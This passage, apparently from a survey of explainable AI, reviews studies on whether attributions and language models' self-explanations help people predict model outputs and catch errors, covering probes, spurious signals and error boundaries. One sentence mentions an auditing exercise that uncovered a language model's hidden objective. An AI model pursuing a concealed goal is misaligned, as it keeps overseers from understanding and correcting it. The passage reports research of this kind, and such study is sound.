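| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The first network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. After seeing a few maps that highlight the ground, a person can work out this rule and apply it to every later photograph. The varied photographs came from a large collection called ImageNet, and the network had misclassified half of them. Its mistakes probably had many causes, so a map of one photograph would be little help in predicting the network's answer for the next. These results suggest that people can learn part of a network's function from attributions if a simple rule describes that part. Participants in Arora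 and colleagues' study had no such rule to find, and they guessed BERT's answers about hotel reviews no better after seeing explanations.

### What people expect after seeing a few answers

Most people who use a language model never study an explanation of it. They judge what else it can do from the answers they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the *human generalisation function*. It takes a question and whether the model answered it correctly, and returns the person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly. For questions with one right answer, expecting a correct answer is the same as predicting the output.

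They collected about 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 tasks and found that a program could predict them from the text of the questions, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways. But the models don't always succeed and fail in the patterns people expect. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it.

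Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so people use a model only where they expect it to be right at least 90% of the time. The weaker model fails at obviously hard questions, and people learn not to give it those. If they give it 100 other questions and it gets 95 right, it scores 95 − 45 = 50 points. The stronger model answers many more questions correctly overall, but some of its mistakes are on questions that look easy. People trust it with those too because they have seen it solve hard problems. If it gets 85 of their 100 questions right, it scores 85 − 135 = −50 points.

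In this example, people would benefit more from knowing where the stronger model fails than from a further improvement in its average accuracy. An explanation might provide that knowledge, and language models can write explanations of their own answers.

### Testing a language model's explanations of itself

A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. It is easy to read but may not describe what happened inside the network. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations probably don't come from genuine introspection, and notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it is asked the same question again. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, so a person who studies explained answers may be studying a slightly different function from the one in ordinary use.

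An explanation that is wrong about the network's internals could still help people predict its answers, as long as the later answers agree with the explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested for this agreement in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require several facts to answer. For each explanation, language models wrote ten related questions whose answers a reader should be able to infer from it. Three people then judged whether the explanation implied a "yes", a "no" or nothing for each question. They had to follow the explanation wherever it applied and use common knowledge to fill the gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores.

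The researchers discarded questions for which the explanation implied nothing and calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer / all remaining questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the remaining questions

In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. The first row of the table shows what happened when the researchers asked about pork belly. The other rows are invented to complete the example.

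| Related question | Implied answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | yes | no |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca? | yes | yes |
| Do most restaurants in Morocco serve ham? | no | no |
| Is it hard to find a cinema in Casablanca? | none | – |

The cinema question doesn't count, and GPT-4 gave the implied answer to two of the other three, so the precision is 67%. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of different words across the two, ignoring words like "is" and "in". The first two questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of six different words, so their similarity is 0.5. The ham question shares no words with either. The average similarity over the three pairs is 0.17, so the generality is 0.83.

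For the StrategyQA questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It made no clear difference whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards. General explanations were no more precise than narrow ones. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01 or 0.02) with how factually correct and coherent people found an explanation.

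The 80% precision is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 considers BLTs hard to find in Casablanca might guess the answers about pork belly and pepperoni just as well. In one check, the researchers made the model justify the answer it had *not* chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. But this changed both the answer and the explanation people saw, so the drop doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

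### Much more confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models, and told them they were predicting the answers of a "robot", which was GPT-4. Participants first saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed whether GPT-4 would answer yes or no to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. They rated their confidence each time and wrote a sentence or two about how they had decided.

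The researchers created the follow-up questions in seven ways, and participants made about 100 predictions for each in each phase.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Condition reversed with "if" | 36% | 40% |
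| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two points is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. It could also come from seeing the questions a second time, since no group repeated them without explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, but their results are better evidence that explanations make people more confident in their predictions.

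The participants' comments suggest why the benefit was so small. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also appeared in the follow-up question. For example, one participant read in an explanation that a national programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to infer GPT-4's answer about which pupils are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, people usually expected the same answer and were right without needing the explanation.

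They struggled most when the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. For example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they have a different shape, would be damaged and are meant as awards for acting. The follow-up question was about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the objection about shape but not the one about purpose, and the explanation doesn't show which objection decided the answer. A loan officer would have the same difficulty with an explanation that listed income and debt as reasons for a rejection without giving their weights.

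Some explanations made predictions worse. One participant guessed correctly at first, but then read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous and switched to the wrong answer.

### How much information self-explanations contain

Much larger studies use language models to make the predictions. These studies can estimate how much useful information the explanations contain, but not what people learn from them. The language model is somewhat like the ideal learner who drew every possible conclusion about the bank's model.

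Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied self-explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and decided whom a self-driving car should spare in moral dilemmas. To get realistic changes, the researchers paired each case with another from the same data that differed in at most two features, rather than inventing an altered description. Five language models, some of them among the 18, then predicted the original model's answer for the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

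The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement an explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, for example, the explanation has added 6 of the 25 points available, a gain of 24%. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Averaged over all models, the gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because some models sometimes answer the same question differently. For one such model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that always predicting its most likely answer would give a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

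In 6% to 15% of cases, the explanation misled all five predictors, most often when it came from a very small model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening. By this principle, it should also have let the car drive on when the men and women changed places, but it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the model's answers to the two dilemmas would have understood its function better than someone who read its explanation.

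Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. If self-explanations contain special information about the model that wrote them, they should help more than these substitutes in predicting that model's outputs.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
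| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, and the difference is statistically clear. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the useful information wasn't specific to the model being predicted. It may have been about the subject, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease, or about how language models in general tend to judge such cases. The second kind is still knowledge of a model's function, though it can't explain why one model answers differently from another.

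### Highlighted evidence and free explanations

Hong and Roth's second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with feature attributions. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia, or said that the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. To make the two types of explanation comparable, the researchers turned the attributions into sentences that named either the sentence or the word in the passage that had most influenced the answer.

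The table shows the average gain across 1,204 pairs of questions and all three models. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent language | +2.1 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.5 |
| Most influential sentence and words within it | +8.6 |
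| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +21.5 |

Among attributions, a plain statement of the most influential sentence helped far more than a fluent version rewritten by a language model. Single words were useless, perhaps because they lose their connections to the rest of the text. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking, where a name counts as support for a claim because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. A separate score for each word can't show that link. Sun argues that no single form of explanation is best for every purpose, and that researchers should measure separately whether an explanation is accurate, whether people find it convincing and whether it helps them.

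The step-by-step reasoning seems clearly the most useful, but much of its value also wasn't specific to the model. Reasoning from one of the models, Llama 3, raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and about the other two models by 18.2 points on average. As in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, a substitute from another model gave most of the improvement. The reasoning probably often included facts from the passage that any competent model would use to answer the next question.

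### Language models in place of people

Hong and Roth gave their StrategyQA test to two language models as well as to students. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, and 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1, compared with two points for the students.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The students had to choose yes or no every time, while the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. The models declined less often when they had explanations. In these results, GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step explanations and the follow-up questions.

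| | GPT-3.5, without | GPT-3.5, with | GPT-4.1, without | GPT-4.1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it guessed | 57% | 91% | 77% | 92% |
| Correct among its guesses | 84% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Correct among all questions | 48% | 81% | 66% | 81% |

Explanations raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy by 33 percentage points, but its accuracy when it guessed by only four. If the language models had tossed a coin whenever they declined to guess, the overall gains would have been about 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4.1. So the explanations did contain some useful information, but less than the reported overall gains suggest.

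The language models were also poor at imitating individual students. On the questions that both had answered, their predictions agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had found better agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and their human judges, and 0.50 among the judges themselves. But these judges had passed an entrance exam and followed strict rules for deciding what an explanation implied. A language model may apply such rules much as a trained person does and still be a poor substitute for someone who is free to rely on habits and hunches.

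Poché and colleagues found a more basic problem. A language model may hardly need the explanations to predict a classifier's outputs. Their simulators often scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the names of the classes. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so these simulators must have predicted at least 40% of its mistakes. Simulators can therefore predict some of a model's errors without any information about it, presumably because certain texts mislead both.

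Poché and colleagues then added explanations of three types: influential words, written reasons, and concepts extracted from the classifier's internal activity. Most of the simulators improved only slightly with any of them. The content of an explanation sometimes made little difference. In a task of identifying people's professions from short biographies, one method connected "dentist" with teeth and dental degrees, while another listed academic words like "professor" and "faculty" that counted against that label. The average score was 0.712 with either method.

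Explanations helped more when the task was difficult, such as distinguishing between similar emotions like anger and annoyance. Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves and adjust their answers only slightly for the explanation. They add that their evidence doesn't prove that simulators ignore explanations, and that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently.

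It therefore matters which results come from people and which from language models.

| Study | Who made the predictions | Effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues, factual questions | people | not measured |
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues, choosing the better of two replies | GPT-4 | not measured |
| Hong and Roth, small study | 28 students | +2 points |
| Hong and Roth, main study | two language models | about +15 and +30 points |
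| Mayne and colleagues | five language models | +4 to +11 points |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | mainly GPT-5 mini | from no gain to about +22 points |
| Poché and colleagues | four language models | mostly small gains |

Only language models made large gains in the table. People might do better with the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study than the 28 students did with GPT-4's, since the tasks were different and most of the models were newer. But we can't infer this from the language models' scores, because a language model can read thousands of explanations without getting tired or overconfident, and it may have been trained on the same data as the model it is predicting, and so have similar tendencies.

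### Giving away the answer and teaching the function

An explanation can raise a person's score at predicting a model's output without teaching them how the model will treat other inputs. If an officer has to predict the decision about the loan applicant at (0.4, 0.3), the sentence "this applicant doesn't earn enough for a loan" reveals the decision, but the officer can't learn from it how much income would be enough or how the model would treat anyone else. The rule "the bank approves people who clearly earn more than they owe" is less certain to produce the right answer for this applicant, but the officer can also use it for the next one.

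The simplest precaution is to test people on inputs that weren't in the explanations, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test. Colin and colleagues also took the explanations away before the test, so participants had to rely on memory. This is harder, and some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples. But a person who still predicts better without the explanations must have learned something about the function.

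Asking about a changed input doesn't always prevent leaks, because the explanation of one answer may contain the answer to the next question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5 mini had to predict how a model would answer when asked for the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. Without an explanation, it predicted a date. After reading the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no date. The reasoning contained the answer to that question, but didn't show how the model handles missing information in general.

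Poché and colleagues showed that leaks can occur even when researchers try to prevent them. To keep simulators from solving the task themselves, they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0". Then they tried an explanation that gave only the original name, for instance "surgeon" for Class 0. Simulators scored higher with it than with any real explanation, because they could again classify the biographies themselves. In the loan example, this would be like calling the bank's two decisions A and B and then explaining that A means "approve". An officer who knows a lot about borrowers would then predict most decisions correctly without learning anything about where the bank draws its line.

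A further experiment in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* resembles Colin and colleagues' design, but uses a language model as the student. The researchers trained a smaller model to imitate a larger model's answers, either from the answers alone or from answers with explanations, and then tested it on new questions without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. Sentence-level attributions had helped GPT-5 mini a good deal when it could read them, but training with them did not reliably help the student model when it was tested without them. The result was similar for the highlighted words in Arora and colleagues' hotel reviews.

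## Recognising when the model is wrong

A loan officer who knows that the bank's model will approve the applicant at (2, 2.2) still needs to know something about borrowers to recognise the approval as a mistake.

### Why an explanation of the model can't reveal errors by itself

Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about recognising when a model is wrong. Both concern a single new input and an explanation computed from the model alone, such as gradients, LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals. They also assume that people have no intuitions about the task, meaning no beliefs about the subject that bear on the right answer.

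The first theorem shows that an explanation can help people who haven't seen the model's output guess it more accurately, provided they use the explanation rationally. The second shows that once people have seen the output, an explanation can't further improve their judgement of the true answer or of whether the model is wrong.

The second theorem relies on the explanation being independent of the true outcome once the input and the model are fixed. For example, a bank could use the same program in two towns. In the first, borrowers repay exactly when their income is greater than their debt, and in the second, exactly when the program's score is above zero. The applicant at (2, 2.2) defaults in the first town and repays in the second. But the program has the same coefficients, gradients and counterfactuals in both, so someone who knows nothing about borrowers can't use them to tell which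 town they are in.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic with a model's help. The model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model connects this word with sports, and so predict how the model will label another article that contains it. But to the alien "basketball" is only a string of bits, so the highlight doesn't help it judge whether the article is about sports, and its best policy is to accept every label.

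A person and a model show *complementary performance* when they are more accurate together than either is alone. For yes-or-no answers, the person can beat the model only by overruling more wrong answers than right ones, and the alien has no way of doing this. Chen and colleagues use the term *discovery tasks* for tasks where people don't already know the truth, such as lending. In these tasks, complementary performance is therefore impossible without some assumption about people's intuitions. In *emulation tasks*, such as naming the object in a photograph, people can see that a label is wrong without any explanation, though an explanation may still help a developer find out how far the fault extends.

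### What people's knowledge of the subject adds

Human readers usually know more than the alien. If a model classifies a hotel review as fake because it contains the word "Chicago", a reader may object that a city's name is irrelevant. If a good education leads a model to predict that a defendant will reoffend, a reader may object that education makes reoffending less likely. The explanation prompts people to use knowledge they already had but would not otherwise have applied.

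Such objections can be mistaken. In the hotel data, "Chicago" was a useful sign of a fake review. The fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who dismissed the explanation would have overruled the model for a bad reason. Working out why the word mattered would have taught the reader something about fake reviews, which Chen and colleagues count as a second way explanations can help people find the truth.

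They also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the eight profiles gave only an age and a level of education. Participants also saw a prediction from an invented model and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the features' names with "feature A" and "feature B".

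People agreed with the model 70.64% of the time when the names were hidden and 54.32% when they were visible. Chen and colleagues had expected this difference, but much of it follows from the profiles they chose. Half of the predictions were surprising, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree or a high income for someone with only a middle-school education. A person who always judged by education would have agreed with exactly half of the predictions, close to the 54.32% agreement when the names were visible.

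A second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. The model predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree, and the explanation highlighted either education or age. Seventy participants had said beforehand that education mattered more and that income rose with both features. They agreed with the model 90.71% of the time when the explanation highlighted education, as they expected, and 83.57% of the time when it highlighted age. Each person saw two profiles of each kind, so the difference is ten answers out of 140, which is statistically significant but small. When the prediction itself contradicted their beliefs, people agreed with it about a quarter of the time.

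Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. It also can't show whether explanations helped people find errors, because the profiles were invented and had no true incomes. The results suggest that people trust a model's answer a little less when the reason for it seems wrong. This caution is useful only if their own beliefs are right.

### Information that the model leaves out of its answer

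For the second theorem, Chen and colleagues must also assume that the output is the best prediction the model can provide, so the model contains no further information that could improve it. Otherwise, an explanation might contain information that corrects the output.

Even the loan model breaks this assumption if it reports only decisions. Suppose that income and debt each vary evenly and independently from 0 to 3. About 13% of the model's approvals are then wrong. Half of the approvals with a score below 1 are wrong, compared with 4% of the others. Most approvals with a score below 0.5 are wrong, so an officer who saw the scores could beat the model by rejecting all these applicants. But the officer would need records of who had repaid to know that rejecting them was a good idea.

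A model can also compute something useful that affects neither its decisions nor its scores. Suppose the bank's program still calculates income minus debt, which an earlier version used, but ignores the result. For the applicant at (2, 2.2) the result is −0.2, and everybody with a negative result defaults. Somebody could never discover this number by testing the program on new applicants. They could find it by inspecting the program's internals, but would again need records of real borrowers to learn that a negative result means default.

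Researchers look for such information in language models by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is right. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. For example, two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a ranking that orders five of them correctly scores 83%.

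Ranking the answers with a probe gave results 40% better on average than ranking them with the model's own probabilities, with a gain of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the cases where a model had given the wrong one, which is 37 times the rate expected by chance.

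So a language model's answer isn't always the best one its internal information allows. But these results don't show how much a person would gain from the internals after making full use of the outputs, because Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, while the scores based on the model's probabilities had no such training.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made a stricter comparison. They trained a classifier on information available without looking inside the network, including the question, the answer, the probabilities of the answer's words and how much the answer varied between attempts. Then they measured how much adding the network's internal activity improved the classifier. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen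 right one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

| Model and task | Outside information | Internal activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recalling security codes | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama, recalling security codes | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

In the recall task, internal activity predicted errors very well but added almost nothing to the outside information, which was nearly enough by itself. It added more in the multiple-choice task, but Llama's improvement of 0.060 shrank to 0.039 when the outside information included everything the model had written, not just the option it chose. These were small models answering specialised questions about computer security, so the figures could be quite different for other models or subjects.

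Some of what a probe picks up may not be specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its internal activity as it read the question. Across all the questions, a different model's activity usually worked about as well, probably because the same questions tend to be difficult for both models. When they considered only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

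*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Before a model had stated its answer, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with a score of 0.758, on the same scale as in the table. A simple classifier using the visible text scored 0.641. A language model trained to judge the text was a stronger baseline, and across different questions the probe did not outperform every text-based method.

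Knowledge of a network's internals can thus reveal errors that knowledge of its input-output behaviour can't, although the advantage is often small when the outputs include probabilities. The internals are also not enough by themselves, because researchers trained these probes on answers already known to be right or wrong. The probes therefore combine information about the model with information about the truth. A person who receives a probe's warning learns that one answer is doubtful, which is useful, but doesn't learn how the network works.

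### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's parameters helps people correct its mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 people, they asked participants to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. But the model used either two of the facts or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The version with two features was:

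price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and estimated the price themselves. A comparison group estimated the prices without a model.

People who saw the model with two weights guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. This fits the trouble people had with the arithmetic on the worksheets.

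Seeing the weights had less effect on whether people followed the model. For the ten apartments with ordinary layouts, people would have done better on average if they had adopted the model's predictions instead of adjusting them. Yet people who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

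The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overestimated both prices. For an apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the two-feature model predicted $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't.

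The result for the apartment with two bathrooms was less clear. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people moved away from the model's prediction, but people who saw them made worse estimates of the real price. People without a model made better estimates than people with one.

A second experiment with 750 people divided all the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants, and found much the same pattern. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. This time, seeing the weights didn't make people worse at correcting the model.

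Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm in the first two experiments. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the strange layout, and people may have *anchored*, meaning that they stayed close to a number they had just considered. People who knew the weights could work out the model's high prediction and had just entered a similar figure. People who didn't know them often assumed that the model would take the layout into account, so they entered a lower figure and stayed closer to that.

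The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and removed this anchor by not asking participants to guess the model's prediction. For two apartments with an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people who saw the model's weights still corrected its predictions less than people who didn't. When a message pointed out the combination, the difference was no longer significant.

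People's anchoring on their own guesses therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the message's effect suggests that they had overlooked the layout. It is a little surprising, though, that three numbers would overwhelm anybody. Perhaps the weights also made the high price seem reasonable. A value of $350,000 per bathroom is plausible for most apartments in that area, and people who saw the calculation may not have asked whether a third bathroom was worth as much to someone with one bedroom. The message could have prompted that question too, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

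A pilot for the third experiment gives some direct evidence about what people learn from visible weights. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it, but after seeing its calculations for earlier ones. Those who had seen the two weights gave estimates closer to the model's predictions. The researchers suspect that these participants remembered the weights and used them to judge the apartments. If so, they had learned the model's parameters, but their picture of the model, g^H, had begun to replace their own picture of the housing market, f^H, so they would make the same mistakes as the model.

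The researchers themselves noticed the large weight on bathrooms, realised that the model would overprice apartments with too many of them, and used this to choose their test cases. Many participants saw the same two weights, but the researchers could choose which apartments to consider and were looking for a fault. Visible parameters may therefore be more useful for planning tests of a model than for judging a particular case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until someone asks for them, flagging unusual cases and having people make their own estimate first. They also warn that results might differ with other models or more expert users.

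### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An image classifier may rely on a *spurious signal*, a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but has no real connection to it. For example, a model that estimates age from X-rays of hands may have learned to associate one hospital's tag with young children. Its answers will look sensible until the tag appears on an adult's X-ray and the model estimates too low an age.

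Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained models to rely on a spurious signal. They added either a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as spurious if this switched its answer to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if no signal did so more than 10% of the time.

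Pixel maps such as gradients and SmoothGrad usually highlighted a tag or stripes when these were present and the model relied on them. When people could look only at images without the tag or stripes, the maps gave no clear sign that the model relied on them. The maps also partly highlighted the tag for normal models, which would cause false alarms. None of the maps worked reliably for the blurred background, which is harder to recognise as a separate object.

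In a further test, 200 people saw the results of a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw the training images that had most influenced the model's answer, and a third set saw results from *TCAV*, which measures how much a model's answer depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

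| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model. Without the warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it 3, one point lower than the normal model, so these explanations may have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that rejects a model only when people clearly object would still have installed this one.

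TCAV is also limited because somebody has to think of a concept before testing it. The teams that found a language model's hidden objective in the auditing exercise had no hint of what to look for, but they could search its training data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic than Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious signals, and it proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this. Even if an explanation contains a sign of the problem, a person has to notice it and know enough about the subject to see why it matters, as a radiologist probably would with a highlighted hospital tag and the alien would not.

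### Learning the errors directly

People can also learn where a model fails without understanding the model or knowing the right answers in advance. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which an AI system called Marvin advises the player on whether each object on an assembly line is defective. The player can accept the advice, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, or press a button that finds the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting therefore pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

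The researchers chose the rule for defective objects at random, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning Marvin's *error boundary*, the line between the objects Marvin gets right and those it gets wrong. In one game, Marvin was always wrong about small circles. One player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, but lost money on small blue ones. After learning about those too, the player made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then began to distrust Marvin on all small circles. The player seems to have compared new objects with earlier ones at first, and learned the general rule later.

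Bansal and colleagues had 25 people play each version of the game and left out the lowest-scoring quarter, so their results may overstate how well people learn. Players earned more when one description, such as "red squares", covered all the model's errors than when they needed two, such as "red squares and small circles". They earned less when the objects had more features.

Exceptions made the errors harder to learn. Players still improved with practice when Marvin was always right outside the error group and sometimes right within it. They hardly improved when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of the others, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical round. They also had less reason to trust Marvin in that version, because accepting its advice about objects outside the group earned about one cent on average instead of four.

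Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can differ in how well people work with them, and recommend choosing models whose errors are easy to describe. In some cases, this might justify a slightly less accurate model. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so it is hard to say how well this advice applies outside the game. Doctors and loan officers already know a lot about their subject, and may wait months or years to find out whether a decision was right.

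Players had to discover Marvin's errors by losing money, but developers could describe a model's known errors to its users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling people how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation for the hotel reviews could add that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. The second theorem doesn't rule out such explanations, because producing them requires comparing the model's predictions with the correct answers. The bank could tell its officers that half of all approvals with a score below 1 are wrong. An officer could then look more closely at the applicant at (2, 2.2), whose score is 0.6, without knowing the model's weights or where it draws the line.
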